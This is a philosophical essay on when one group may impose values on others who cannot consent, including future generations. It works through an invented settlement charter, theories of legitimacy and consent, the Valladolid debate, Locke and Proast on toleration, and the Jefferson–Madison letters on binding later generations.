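# Whose Values Should Decide a Shared Future: Imposing, Suggesting and Choosing for People Who Cannot Consent

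## What it means to impose values, offer them, or decide for others

Some decisions settle how other people will live, what they will come to value, or even which people will exist. Parents make such decisions on a small scale, and missionaries, colonial governments, constitution writers and eugenicists have made them on a large one. Philosophers have argued for centuries about when anyone may do this, and the argument is hardest when the people affected reject the deciders' values or have not been born yet. The debate includes sixteenth-century disputes over forced conversion and present ones over who should shape the far future. Much of it depends on a few distinctions, which are easier to see in an invented case than in the history.

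Suppose 100 founders are writing the charter of a settlement on empty land. A few thousand people will arrive in the first decade. Over the following centuries, millions will live there, nearly all of them born there. The founders believe that land should belong to everyone in common, but they know that many decent people disagree. They can make the charter permanent, for instance by building a water system that shuts off any district that departs from it. They can write a charter that later inhabitants may amend. Or they can leave only advice that no one has to follow.

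Fixing the charter permanently would be lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that guide the future. It would also be an imposition, because it settles a matter for others in a way they cannot decline. Shaping people by means that bypass their own judgment is also imposition, even without a charter. The letter is an offer because it gives the settlers reasons and information that they remain free and able to reject. The amendable charter could be close to an offer or an imposition, depending on the amendment rule. It is something like a standing proposal if a simple majority can change it, but it is more or less fixed if change requires the approval of nine-tenths of every district.

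The power asymmetry between the founders and later settlers is unusually extreme. In *Automatic Authorities*, a chapter on the power that people exercise through computer systems, Lazar (2024) counts one person as having power over another when the first can significantly affect the second's interests, options, beliefs and desires, and not vice versa. Lazar measures this power by how deeply it affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how many people a single holder can affect. The founders' power is great by all three measures. Employees can quit and voters can remove a government, but settlers can neither answer founders who died two centuries ago nor affect them in return.

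### A scale of influence

Between the letter and the water system lie many other ways of trying to make common ownership last.

| Act | What the founders might do | What a later settler can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Leave flood records and an account of how earlier communes fared | Check the facts, or ignore them |
| Advising | Recommend common ownership | Ignore it |
| Arguing | Set out the case, with the objections | Answer it |
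| Setting a default | Make land common unless a district votes otherwise | Opt out, if she knows she can |
| Paying | Sell water cheaply to districts that keep land common | Turn down the discount, if she can afford to |
| Restricting | Forbid private holdings above a certain size | Choose among what is left |
| Forcing | Expel anyone who fences a field | Comply or go |
| Forming the chooser | Raise every child to find private land unthinkable | Very little, since she would have to reject it with the mind it gave her |

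Public health has a similar well-known scale, the "intervention ladder", which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics set out in a 2007 report and restated in *Written evidence (FPO0045)* to a British parliamentary committee in 2019. At the bottom, a government does nothing or only monitors. Higher up, it informs people (eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day), enables them (cycle lanes, free fruit) or changes a default (a restaurant serves something healthier than chips unless the diner asks for chips). Above that, it offers a tax break on bicycles, taxes cigarettes or takes unhealthy ingredients out of food. At the top, it removes choice by isolating infectious patients. The more intrusive the measure, the stronger the justification it needs. The ladder has no separate rung for forming the chooser, perhaps because a health ministry mostly deals with people who already have preferences.

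To place an act on such a scale, it is better to ask whether the recipients can understand what the founders are doing, whether they can refuse it, whether they or their successors can undo it, and whether it works through their own reasons than to go by what the act is called. For example, cheap water that would be a payment in a wet country is close to force in a desert, because the poorer districts there cannot do without it.

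The test about reasons is the hardest to pin down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised March 2026) surveys forms of influence between rational persuasion and coercion. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon who exploits this tells no lie, but still influences the patient by something other than the operation's merits. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which fits the surgeon's case but fits guilt trips and nagging poorly, since the target usually notices both. So an act can be easy to understand and still not work through a person's reasons. Even plain information can steer people through the choice of what to include, as when a founder leaves records only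 of the communes that flourished. The most extreme case in the entry is what it calls global manipulation, the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states. Ordinary schooling is nowhere near that, but a school system that the founders design and nobody can alter is somewhat closer to it.

Any single ranking will also mislead in places. A two-week quarantine is harsher than a mild default that nobody can repeal, but the default may govern for centuries. Small influences also add up. Lazar points out that someone who shifts each voter by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one of them, yet may decide an election in an evenly divided country. And interference doesn't always reduce freedom. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the Nuffield scheme assumes people are most autonomous when others leave them alone, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which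 some interventions add to autonomy. *Snakes and ladders* goes further and argues that the ladder is likely to produce poor decisions. The settlement example supports the milder objection. A rule that forbids the first generation to sell off the only river restricts that generation but keeps options open for all later ones. The scale is still useful for judging how much explanation an act needs, though not whether the explanation succeeds.

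### Good results and the right to decide

The founders will probably defend their charter by its results, saying that common land will keep the settlement fair and peaceful. Even if they are right, there is a separate question of method, which covers whether they deceived anyone, whether they apply the rules consistently, and whether people can contest a ruling. A third question is why these 100 people get to decide at all, which stays open even if the charter works well and the founders behave impeccably. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" questions. He calls a good answer to "who" proper authority, but he notes in *Lecture I* (2024) that most political philosophers call it legitimacy, meaning a decider's right to make a decision, as distinct from whether the decision is a good one.

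*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky investments. You have an excellent record as an investor, you care about her, and you would manage her finances properly. She would end up better off if you ran them, but that doesn't give you the right to do so. If you took over her account, she would have a valid complaint even if her balance grew.

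Lazar says that a good purpose may override the objection to someone's power without resolving it. Stone and Mittelstadt mention the laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. Preventing murder was reason enough for the state to enforce them, but doing so did not make the regime more legitimate. Lazar's own example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Google and Apple chose a contact-tracing design for phones that protected privacy but could not feed into manual tracing by health authorities. He objects that the companies should not have been the ones to make that choice, even though they may have struck the right balance.

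Not everyone separates competence from the right to rule so sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that the normal way to establish authority is to show that people will comply better with the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority's directives than if they judge for themselves. By that test, competence counts heavily towards a right to rule. Taken alone, the test seems to give you authority over your friend's savings. It works better for the founders' flood walls, since no settler wants to drown and the founders may know the river. It works much less well for common ownership, because people disagree about whether the settlers have reason to hold land in common, and the founders would have to assume the answer to pass the test.

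John Rawls, the American political philosopher, also linked justice to legitimacy, but more loosely, holding that just institutions are always legitimate while legitimate ones can be unjust. Philip Pettit argues that either can exist without the other. For Pettit, a just state protects its citizens from domination (being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere), but it may still be illegitimate if it imposes that order in the wrong way. The example of the friend's bank account supports Pettit's view. If a just order legitimated whoever brought it about, its founders would only need to be right about what is just to be entitled to impose it.

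Sociologists, however, often follow Max Weber in calling a regime legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. This would be a very bad measure for the settlement, because settlers who grow up under the charter will mostly believe in it, and would mostly have believed in a different one. Stone and Mittelstadt observe that people become less willing to re-examine an institution as it becomes part of daily life, and that the public thought well of Enron until the facts came out.

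### Consent, and what people offer in its place

Actual consent is the most familiar answer to who may decide. Stone and Mittelstadt give the usual conditions, which are that the person must know enough to make a considered decision and must have reasonable alternatives. The founders can get this consent from one another, and from early arrivals who read the charter and had somewhere else to go. Even then, the consent may not be valid "for ever". *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) sets out an argument that nobody can validly give irrevocable consent to the use of her own body, because she cannot be sufficiently informed when she gives it. Sun thinks the norms for property are different, so the argument does not apply directly to a charter about land, but people who make a promise covering every future circumstance similarly lack information.

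Defenders of the charter may argue that people born in the settlement tacitly consent to it by not objecting. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke held that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether she owns an estate there, lodges for a week or merely travels on the highway. But he thought that the obligation ends when the enjoyment ends, and that living quietly under a country's laws does not make anyone a member of it. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume rejected even this limited claim. He argued that a person can consent in this way only if she thinks the matter depends on her choice, and that a poor labourer who knows no foreign language has no real choice about leaving. He compared the labourer to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and whose staying aboard does not show that he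 consents to the captain's rule. Someone born in the settlement is in the same position, and would still be if the founders allowed her to leave but she had nowhere to go.

Hypothetical consent is the claim that people would agree if someone asked them under suitable conditions. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, starts from a case where it looks compelling. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion. She can't consent, but surely she would if she could, and that seems to make the transfusion permissible. Enoch then presents two objections. The first is that consent works because someone exercises a power to permit, and a power that nobody exercised has no effect, just as water that would have been there doesn't help a thirsty person. The second is that the patient would consent because she wants to go on living, so the transfusion is permissible because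 of that desire, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification.

Enoch partly defends hypothetical consent, arguing that it can protect a person's non-alienation (living in a way that fits her own deep commitments) but not her sovereignty (having the say over her own affairs). Actual consent protects both. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that hypothetical consent can make power legitimate but cannot create a duty to obey. The founders are badly placed to use either defence. Doctors can guess what the patient wants because she already has wants, but the settlers' commitments don't exist yet, and the charter will help to produce them.

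That leaves later endorsement, which is approval after the fact by people whom a decision affected or created. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, traces the idea to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who in 1972 described parental control as a wager that the child will eventually see its wisdom. The standard objection is that approval comes too late to be permission. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, borrows the example of a theft that the owner later approves of, which is still a theft. Chwang concedes that being glad is not the same as consenting. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you can be delighted and still demand compensation. Chwang's account depends instead on your no longer minding and giving up the claim, which people can do afterwards as well as beforehand.

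This is a reasonable account of two adults settling up over a wet bag, but it helps the founders much less. Chwang lists the objection that later endorsement would license mind control. Prior consent can be manipulated too, but few manipulators control their victim's entire upbringing. A school that teaches gratitude to the founders will produce grateful settlers, so the settlers' endorsement is evidence in the founders' favour only to the extent that they could have withheld it.

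### Disagreement about values

Some of the quarrel over land may be factual. If only one side thinks common fields yield less grain, a few harvests could settle the question. Any disagreement that remains once both sides agree on the facts is moral. Two settlers may accept the same figures for yields, incomes and disputes, and still differ over whether a family's claim to the field it has worked for forty years outweighs everyone's claim to an equal share.

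Moral realists hold that such a question has a true answer, independent of what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, a whole society can be wrong about land even if everyone in it agrees, as whole societies were wrong about slavery. Realism does not imply that the truth is easy to find or that any particular group has found it.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone cares about. Some think moral statements express attitudes and do not describe anything. Others think moral standards are real but made by people, through agreements, practices or shared commitments. An anti-realist can condemn slavery as fiercely as anyone, but she denies that the condemnation reports an independent fact.

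Even if someone could settle this dispute, the founders would still not know what they may do. Suppose realism is true and the founders have the right answer about land. They are then in your position with your friend's savings, where being correct does not yet give you a right to take over. A realist may reply that there is also a truth about who may decide, and that the wise should decide. The realist may be right, but this is a further moral claim that needs its own argument, because it does not follow from realism alone. Realism also gives the founders a reason for caution, because if there is a truth, they can be wrong about it.

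If anti-realism is true, it doesn't follow that nobody may impose their values, though people sometimes infer this from the idea that nobody's values are better than anybody else's. "Nobody may impose values" is itself a moral claim, so it would have no more independent backing than any other. Nor may the founders conclude that they can impose their values, since the lack of an independent fact against doing so doesn't entitle them to do it. Stone and Mittelstadt say that their conditions for legitimate power don't presuppose realism, and that people may well have constructed them. Either way, somebody has to argue for the conditions. Public justification is one proposal that tries to manage without settling moral disagreement. It requires those who hold power to give reasons that everyone subject to it could reasonably accept.

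### Why the founders cannot simply stand aside

You can usually leave a living adult alone. If you don't interfere with your friend's savings, she will manage them as she sees fit, well or badly. The founders cannot leave future generations alone in this way. If they burn the charter, the first arrivals will divide the land by whatever custom they brought with them, and their children will grow up thinking that custom is natural. Someone still has to pick the site, lay the first road and teach the first class in some language. Some of these choices will affect who meets whom, and so who is born.

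The settlers also never reach a moment when they could start afresh. People are born and die every hour, and newcomers learn to live from those already there. Hume wrote that if human generations replaced one another all at once, like silkworms and butterflies, each new one might choose its own government without regard to the last. Ordinary life is full of the same kind of influence. Gunderson cites the bioethicist Søren Holm's remark that choosing which country to live in has far-reaching effects on one's descendants, and few people think that parents need their descendants' consent to emigrate.

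Brad Allenby, then an environmental executive at AT&T, named the problem in *Temporal Imperialism*, a GreenBiz column about environmental policy. He argued that the living cannot avoid imposing on future people, who are powerless to object, and often do it without noticing. His remedy is to improve future people's choices instead of imposing ours. That is attractive, and it gives the founders a reason to prefer the amendable charter to the water system, but they cannot keep every option open. Land cannot both stay common for a century and be built up into private family estates, so a founder who wants to leave good choices behind must already have some view about which choices are worth having.

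The lack of a neutral option is easy to misuse as an excuse. The encyclopedia entry on manipulation describes a man traveling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of the crowding to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the shove. A founder makes the same excuse by arguing that somebody's customs will prevail in the settlement anyway, so they may as well be the founders' own.

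## 1550 to 1692: converting people by force or by argument

In April 1550, the emperor Charles V, who also ruled Spain, ordered his subjects to stop their conquests in the Americas because he doubted whether they were just. He called a panel of theologians and royal officials to Valladolid to hear arguments for and against conquest. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, the hearing opened on 15 August with a three-hour speech defending conquest by Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar of Aristotle and the crown's official historian. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and bishop who had spent much of his life in the Americas, took five days to answer him. The panel met again in April and May 1551.

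The panel had wanted advice on which laws would let missionaries preach in the New World, and bring its peoples under the king, without burdening his conscience. The two speakers narrowed this to whether the king could lawfully make war on the Indians before anyone preached to them, so as to subject them to his rule and then teach them more easily. Carman, a scholar of the period's arguments about just war, quotes this question as recorded by Domingo de Soto, the panel member who summarised both cases. No indigenous person spoke on either side. Castilla Urbano (2025), in *La controversia de Valladolid entre Las Casas y Sepúlveda*, describes a discussion about conquerors and conquered that the conquerors held among themselves. Unlike the founders of the invented settlement, the participants were deciding for people who were already alive and whom they could have asked.

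### Sepúlveda's case for war first

Soto found four reasons for war against the Indians in Sepúlveda's speech. Sepúlveda argued that war was a just punishment for their sins, above all idolatry, and that they were slow-witted and servile by nature and so had to obey more gifted people. He also argued that preaching to them would be easier once they were subjects, and that war would protect the people they sacrificed. A later wording of Soto's summary appears in Las Casas's *Colección de las obras del venerable obispo de Chiapa*, a Paris edition of 1822.

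Las Casas argued that Spain had no standing to punish. In the twelve replies he wrote between the two sessions, translated in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes, 2023), he accepts that idolatry is a sin and that a king may outlaw it in his own kingdom, but says that nobody can make law for another's territory. He also pointed out that in the Old Testament God ordered the Israelites to destroy only the idolaters of Canaan. Sepúlveda replied, in Las Casas's *Controversia Las Casas-Sepúlveda*, that many highway robbers also escape execution, yet robbery is still a capital crime. This answers the biblical point well but not the point about jurisdiction, because a robber has broken the law of the place where he robs. However, the jurisdiction argument protects people only until they are conquered. Once they are the king's subjects, he may forbid their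 worship, though Las Casas, following Thomas Aquinas, wanted him to hold back where a ban would cause bloodshed or put people off conversion.

Sepúlveda took the claim about natural inferiority from Aristotle. In the extracts in Christian History Institute's *The Great Debate*, he argues that Spanish rule would benefit the Indians more than the Spaniards, because the Indians would gain virtue and true religion, which he ranks above gold and silver. Las Casas mainly denied that the Indians were inferior. He argued that they lived in organised societies, with rulers and with laws that fixed penalties for crimes, and that their crafts were different from Spain's but not useless. He was right, and it badly needed saying, but the defence is risky because a later conqueror could look for a people who do fail the test. Three centuries later, John Stuart Mill made an exception to liberty for peoples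 he judged unready for it. Las Casas also replied more generally that nobody is born already taught and that every people has the understanding and will to learn by persuasion. One could also accept Sepúlveda's facts and still reject his conclusion, because greater ability does not give anyone the right to take control of what belongs to others, just as a skilled investor may not seize a friend's savings.

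Las Casas took most care in answering the third reason, that preaching goes better after conquest. His argument was roughly that nobody can prove the articles of Christian faith by natural reason alone, so a hearer has to take them partly on trust. She will trust a preacher only if he seems honest and wants nothing from her. An army that has just killed her children and taken her land destroys that trust, and she will hate whatever comes from the same nation. If she converts anyway, she does so out of fear and only pretends to believe. Las Casas added that people who had never heard of Christianity also had good reason to suspect that the first missionaries were spies.

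In his answers to Las Casas, Sepúlveda says that Christians may use force to bring people under their rule and take away their idols, but that conversion must be voluntary and brought about only by gentleness and loving persuasion. Las Casas therefore had to show that it was wrong to force people even to listen. In the translation by Glanville and colleagues, he cites Christ's instruction to the apostles to leave a town that would not hear them and shake its dust from their feet. He said the church could remove obstacles that others had maliciously put in a preacher's way, but could not make unwilling people listen. On this view, people who are offered a belief must be free to leave before they have heard all of it. The biblical precedent would persuade only Christians, but everyone on the panel was Christian.

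### The victims of sacrifice

Sepúlveda's last reason concerns the victims of human sacrifice, while the other three concern the sins, abilities or salvation of the people whom Spain would conquer. If a priest has heard about Christianity and rejected it, respect for his judgment is a reason to leave his beliefs alone, but not a reason to let him cut out a captive's heart. The captive has a judgment too, and it very probably differs from the priest's.

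According to Carman, Las Casas responded that the wars were a worse evil than the sacrifices, that sacrifice was an excusable error almost every society had made at some time, and that it did not violate natural law.

The comparison of evils became a dispute over numbers. Sepúlveda said that the people of New Spain, roughly modern Mexico, had sacrificed more than 20,000 victims a year, so thirty years of Spanish rule had saved 600,000. In the text that Glanville and colleagues translate, Las Casas replied that the true figure was not even fifty a year, since otherwise the Spaniards would not have found so many people there, and that twenty million people had died since the Spaniards came. He was almost certainly wrong about the fifty. Carman reports that scholars tend to agree that sacrifice took place on a large scale, though they avoid even rough estimates. But Las Casas's argument didn't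 depend on so low a figure. If his count of the dead was anywhere near right, the conquest had led to more than thirty deaths for each life Sepúlveda claimed it had saved. Epidemics caused many of those deaths, which weakens the comparison as a case against war as such, but the killing and enslavement that Las Casas described were real.

Las Casas also argued from necessity. Suppose that soldiers in a just war storm a fortress with children inside. He thought the children's deaths are accidental and excusable if the soldiers cannot win any other way, but the soldiers are to blame if they could have won without storming it. He compared war in the Indies to the second case, because preaching could end the sacrifices without it. This is the weakest part of his reply, because preaching takes years and he does not say what anyone owes to the people who die in the meantime.

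Las Casas's argument from excusable error is startling for a sixteenth-century bishop. He argued that people who sacrifice a human being are offering their god the most valuable thing they have. God told Abraham to sacrifice Isaac, and Romans and Gauls had made such offerings in times of danger. Las Casas even held that people who sincerely but falsely believe a god requires human sacrifice are bound by conscience to defend it. This is a serious reason not to punish the priests, but a much weaker reason not to stop them. A sleepwalker carrying a knife is innocent too, and others may still restrain him.

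The argument then rests on the harm war does, and Las Casas seems to have seen this. In Soto's summary, Las Casas lists the persecution of innocent people among six cases in which war against unbelievers might be allowable. He then says it is better to permit some deaths than to start a war that would bring greater evils and might not even stop the killing. So he conceded, or nearly conceded, that protecting innocent people can justify war, but denied that it did so here. He would have found it much harder to oppose a quick rescue with few casualties. Sepúlveda, for his part, used his principle to justify more than it supports. By his own account, rulers may fight until the sacrifices cease. That does not entitle them to stay afterwards, take the land or choose the next generation's religion.

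The panel issued no known joint verdict. History Today reports that at least one judge did not deliver his opinion until 1557, and EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, says little is known about the panel's procedure. The editor's preface to the 1822 collection states that Las Casas won, and at least one modern historian agrees, but the surviving record doesn't show who won. Las Casas had the papers printed in Seville in 1552, and Sepúlveda denounced the book to the Inquisition. The conquests continued, and in 1573 Philip II, Charles's son, issued an ordinance on future discoveries that banned the word "conquest" and recommended "pacification".

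### Locke's three considerations

Christians used the same arguments against one another. Sepúlveda had relied on Augustine's reading of a line in Luke's Gospel, "compel them to come in", and preachers were still using it against religious minorities in the 1680s. In 1685 Louis XIV withdrew the limited toleration granted to French Protestants, and thousands fled. According to Goldie (2010), in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, Locke wrote his reply to this argument in Holland just afterwards. It came out in 1689, the year the English parliament granted toleration to Protestants outside the Church of England.

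Locke, in *Letter Concerning Toleration*, gives three reasons why the care of souls is no business of a ruler.

1. Rulers have no commission over souls. There is no sign that God gave anyone authority to compel another person's religion. The people cannot grant that authority either, because nobody can make himself believe whatever someone else prescribes.
2. Force cannot produce belief. A ruler's power consists of outward penalties, while saving faith is an inward conviction. Prison and confiscation can change what people profess, but this only adds hypocrisy to their other sins.
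3. Even if force could change minds, it would not save souls. There is one true religion, and princes disagree about which it is. If everyone had to follow the ruler's faith, one country would be right and the rest of the world would have to follow its princes into error. People would owe their salvation or damnation to where they were born.

Locke writes that "it is one thing to persuade, another to command," so a ruler, like anyone else, may still argue for his religion.

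The first reason depends a good deal on the others. Locke's opponents thought that God *had* given Christian princes such a commission, and they could quote their own texts in support. As for consent, I can't decide to believe something because a magistrate orders it, but I can put myself in the hands of a teacher or an abbot, knowing that I will probably come to believe what he does. If I can consent to that, the objection to giving a prince the same power must be either that he would fail to change my mind or that he might change it for the worse, which are Locke's second and third reasons.

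### Proast's objection

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman who resented the new toleration, attacked the second reason in 1690. As Goldie explains, Proast conceded that penalties cannot directly convince anyone. But he thought that people mostly inherit their beliefs and hold them from habit, without having weighed them. A penalty, he argued, could make them consider arguments they would otherwise ignore, provided that a preacher was at hand to supply the arguments. For example, a dissenter who is fined each week he stays away from the parish church might go to save the money, hear a sermon, think about its arguments for the first time and be persuaded. Sepúlveda had divided the work in much the same way, with soldiers making people listen and missionaries persuading them.

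Locke answered in a *Second Letter* (1690) and a very long *Third Letter* (1692). He argued that if the offence is failing to think, it makes no sense to fine only dissenters, since many members of the national church had never examined their religion, while some dissenters had thought about theirs a great deal. He also objected that a dissenter who listened carefully and still disagreed would have to keep paying under Proast's scheme, so the fine would really be for his opinion. These objections damage the laws Proast wanted more than his underlying idea, because a better-designed law could meet them. It might require everybody, Anglicans included, to attend lectures on both sides, and then leave them alone. Goldie notes that some modern interpreters think Locke could not sustain his position, and they seem to be right on the narrow issue of whether force can ever help to change beliefs.

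Proast said that he was licensing force only for the true religion, so that a Catholic or Muslim ruler could not claim the same right. Locke also replied that a ruler can rely only on his own conviction about which religion is true, so if all rulers are told to enforce the true religion, each will enforce the one he believes in.

### Inefficacy and symmetry

Locke's second reason, that force cannot change beliefs, is strongest when the persecutor has only crude methods and the target is an adult with settled convictions. It fails where a government can shape what people come to believe. A government that cannot make a woman believe something may still decide which books she can buy and which preachers she can hear, and it can send her children to its own schools (how far schooling changes beliefs is an empirical question, which later researchers have tested). Spanish America is an awkward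 case for Las Casas because many descendants of the first converts became sincere Catholics, whatever the converts privately thought. Locke's reason is also the wrong objection to persecution, because a persecutor who accepts that his method doesn't work can look for a better one.

The argument from symmetry starts from the fact that every ruler believes his own religion is true. Goldie calls it the "Alpine argument", because the official truth changed as a traveller crossed the Alps. If rulers generally accept a right to enforce the true religion, Protestants will enforce theirs in England, Catholics theirs in France and Muslims theirs in Turkey. At most one of these religions is wholly true, so most of the force will push people away from the truth. Someone who wants as many people as possible to reach the truth should therefore oppose the right, even if he is certain of his own religion.

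This argument holds even if force can change minds, as Locke supposes when he introduces it. The better force works, the more alarming the problem becomes. When persecution fails, a mistaken prince's subjects only pretend to agree and still privately know what they think, but when it succeeds, they sincerely believe his mistake and bring up their children in it.

Proast could have said that courts are in the same position. Judges are supposed to punish the guilty but can punish only the people they *believe* guilty, and nobody wants to abolish courts for that reason. But judges share methods for testing evidence, higher courts can correct them, and we have some reason to think that they are right much more often than not. Seventeenth-century princes had no common test for religions, and their disagreement alone shows that most of them were wrong. So the symmetry argument is strongest against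 imposing beliefs that people have no agreed way to check, and would be a poor objection to a mayor who made everyone boil their water during a cholera outbreak.

One reason for an English Protestant to give up persecution was to avoid giving French Catholics an argument for persecuting Protestants. This reason doesn't apply to a power without rivals, such as the 100 founders on their empty land. But the founders still have to explain why their confidence in common ownership should count for more than the equal confidence of all the other groups who would have written a different charter.

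Symmetry helps much less with the sacrifices. Sepúlveda was sure that the killing was wrong and the priests were sure that it was a duty, so each side could accuse the other of enforcing its own opinion. If that were enough to rule out force, nobody could protect anyone from a sincere attacker. Locke avoids this problem by giving rulers charge of what he calls civil interests, which are life, liberty, health and possessions. He says later in the *Letter* that a congregation may not sacrifice infants, because killing them is also unlawful outside worship. There is a good reason to draw the line there, whatever one thinks of the religion, because sacrifice ends the victim's chance to hear his neighbours' arguments and change his mind, which a heretic keeps when the ruler leaves her alone.

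### How far the tolerance went

Las Casas and Sepúlveda disagreed about how to convert the Indians, but History Today points out that both wanted them to become Christians, and Las Casas expected them to become Spanish subjects as well. For regions where missionaries could not go safely, he proposed that Spain build forts on the nearest frontier it already held and trade peacefully until the inhabitants trusted the Spaniards enough to admit preachers. After conversion they would keep their property but acknowledge the king and pay him something. This plan was far better than war, but its goal was fixed, and it set no number of refusals that Spain would have to accept as final.

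Locke hoped to convert people too, and Goldie describes his *Letter* as an essay in "evangelical tolerance". Even so, Locke said that no pagan, Muslim or Jew should lose civil rights because of religion, and that nobody should punish Native Americans for rejecting Christianity. But he refused toleration to atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind people who feared no divine punishment. He also excluded Catholics, though Goldie thinks he left room in theory for tolerating them, since he objected mainly to their allegiance to a pope who claimed power over kings. These exclusions rest on supposed harm to others, as Sepúlveda's last reason did, but Locke had far less evidence of harm than Sepúlveda, who could point to the bodies of sacrificed captives. Locke offered no evidence that atheists broke their word more often than Christians, and his contemporaries Spinoza and Pierre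 Bayle rejected the exclusion of atheists.

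## 1789 to 1791: whether one generation may bind the next

Las Casas and Locke defended living people, who could refuse what others wanted for them. A century after Locke's *Letter*, Thomas Jefferson considered people who could not refuse because they had not yet been born. He was then the American minister in Paris, and *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Conner, 2025) recounts that he had discussed the new United States Constitution there with the Marquis de Lafayette and the pamphleteer Thomas Paine in early 1788. On 6 September 1789 he wrote to James Madison, who had done much to draft that constitution, asking whether one generation has a right to bind another and answering that it does not.

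### Jefferson's argument

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson begins with a principle he calls self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct, a term from Roman law, is the right to use something and take its produce without owning it or using it up. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls the principle a cliché by Jefferson's day, since writers on natural law had repeated it for more than a century. Jefferson still drew substantial conclusions from it, in roughly these steps.

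1. When a man dies, his land stops being his and goes back to society. His child or his creditor may get it, but only because society has made a rule to that effect.
2. So nobody has a natural right to load his debts onto his land or onto whoever holds it next. If he had, he could spend several generations' produce in his own lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead.
3. A society has only the rights of its members added together, so a whole generation has no natural right to burden the next one either.
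4. A society can order an heir to pay his father's debts, but nobody stands above two generations to give them such an order. Each is to the other like an independent nation.

Jefferson supposes that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took up the entire rent of France. He argues that the French of 1789 would not have to leave and give the country to the bankers, because their right to the soil came from nature and not from their ancestors. He then extends the argument to law. Because the living are masters of the land and of their own persons, and government deals with nothing else, no society can make a perpetual constitution or even a perpetual law.

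The third step is weaker than it looks. Jefferson lets majorities rule throughout, but adding up individual rights cannot give a majority the right to rule a minority, because no individual has a right to make her neighbour obey her. The fourth step is also strained, because France and Genoa can keep apart, while parents and children share houses, debts and parliaments.

### The nineteen years

To work out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagined one whose members were all born on the same day, turned 21 together and died together 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, unlike Hume's silkworms, so Jefferson turned to a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon.

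The table gives the ages at which 23,994 people died. Jefferson supposes a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at those ages, so that its size never changes. It always contains 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 are over 21, and 10,675 people reach 21 each year. He calculates how long it takes for half of the adults alive on a given day to die. Because the mix of ages never changes, the number of today's adults who will still be alive in ten years equals the number who are over 31 now. Half of today's adults, about 174,200, will therefore be dead in the time it takes a 21-year-old to reach the median adult age. Jefferson's result is 18 years and 8 months, which puts the median at 39 years and 8 months, and he rounds the term to 19 years. After that, most of the adults who made a law are dead, and Jefferson calls enforcing it any longer "an act of force and not of right".

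People now live longer. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the official American figures. At those death rates, a society with 100,000 births a year would always contain 5,812,874 people over 21, of whom almost exactly half, 2,907,925, would be over 51. Jefferson's method therefore now gives a term of 30 years, or about 31 if adulthood begins at 18. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* has separate figures for each sex, which give a term of about 29 years for men and about 31 for women.

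Jefferson expected the term to vary with climate and occupation, so a different number does not refute him. But the term grows as people live longer, so a constitution may bind the children of those who adopted it for longer, which is odd for an argument meant to protect the young. A woman who turns 21 a year after a constitution takes effect had no say in it, and on the modern term she would be 50 when it lapsed. If the objection to old laws is that people live under them without having agreed to them, it applies to her from her first day as an adult.

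The calculation also counts every adult who was alive, though presumably only those who approved matter. Suppose that 60% of adults of every age vote for a constitution. Its supporters stop being a majority of the electorate once a sixth of them have died, which takes a little under ten years at 2024 death rates. A 51% majority would last about fourteen months. So neither 19 nor 30 years is a natural limit. Jefferson's better claim, which doesn't need a number, is that the wishes of dead legislators do not by themselves oblige anyone to do anything. He held this view all his life. In *Thomas Jefferson to John Cartwright, 5 June 1824*, he wrote that rights can belong only to persons, and that "the dead are not even things".

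### Repeal or expiry

Jefferson expected the objection that a generation is already free if it can repeal the laws it inherits. He answered that the power to repeal laws would be as good as having them expire only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which is true of no government. The people cannot assemble on their own, he argued, and their representation is unequal and often corrupt. Factions take control of the public councils, and every bill has to get past various checks.

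If nobody manages to act, a law that lasts until repeal stays in force, while a law that needs renewal lapses. Suppose the settlement's assembly has 100 members and needs 67 votes to pass anything. If the founders make common ownership last until it is repealed, 34 members can keep it for ever. If they make it lapse unless renewed, keeping it takes 67 votes. The same members with the same opinions can end up with different land laws, depending on which default the founders chose. This is an early account of how defaults favour the people who set them, and of why an amendable charter can still be an imposition.

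Madison replied to Jefferson that whatever makes repeal difficult also makes renewal difficult, and that a failed renewal may leave a country with no law at all. In the settlement, 34 members who disliked common ownership could let it lapse, but there might then be no alternative with 67 votes. Expiry also favours people who would benefit from the resulting confusion.

### Madison on debts and improvements

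Madison's reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, divides a society's acts into constitutions, laws that contain a promise not to revoke them, and ordinary laws.

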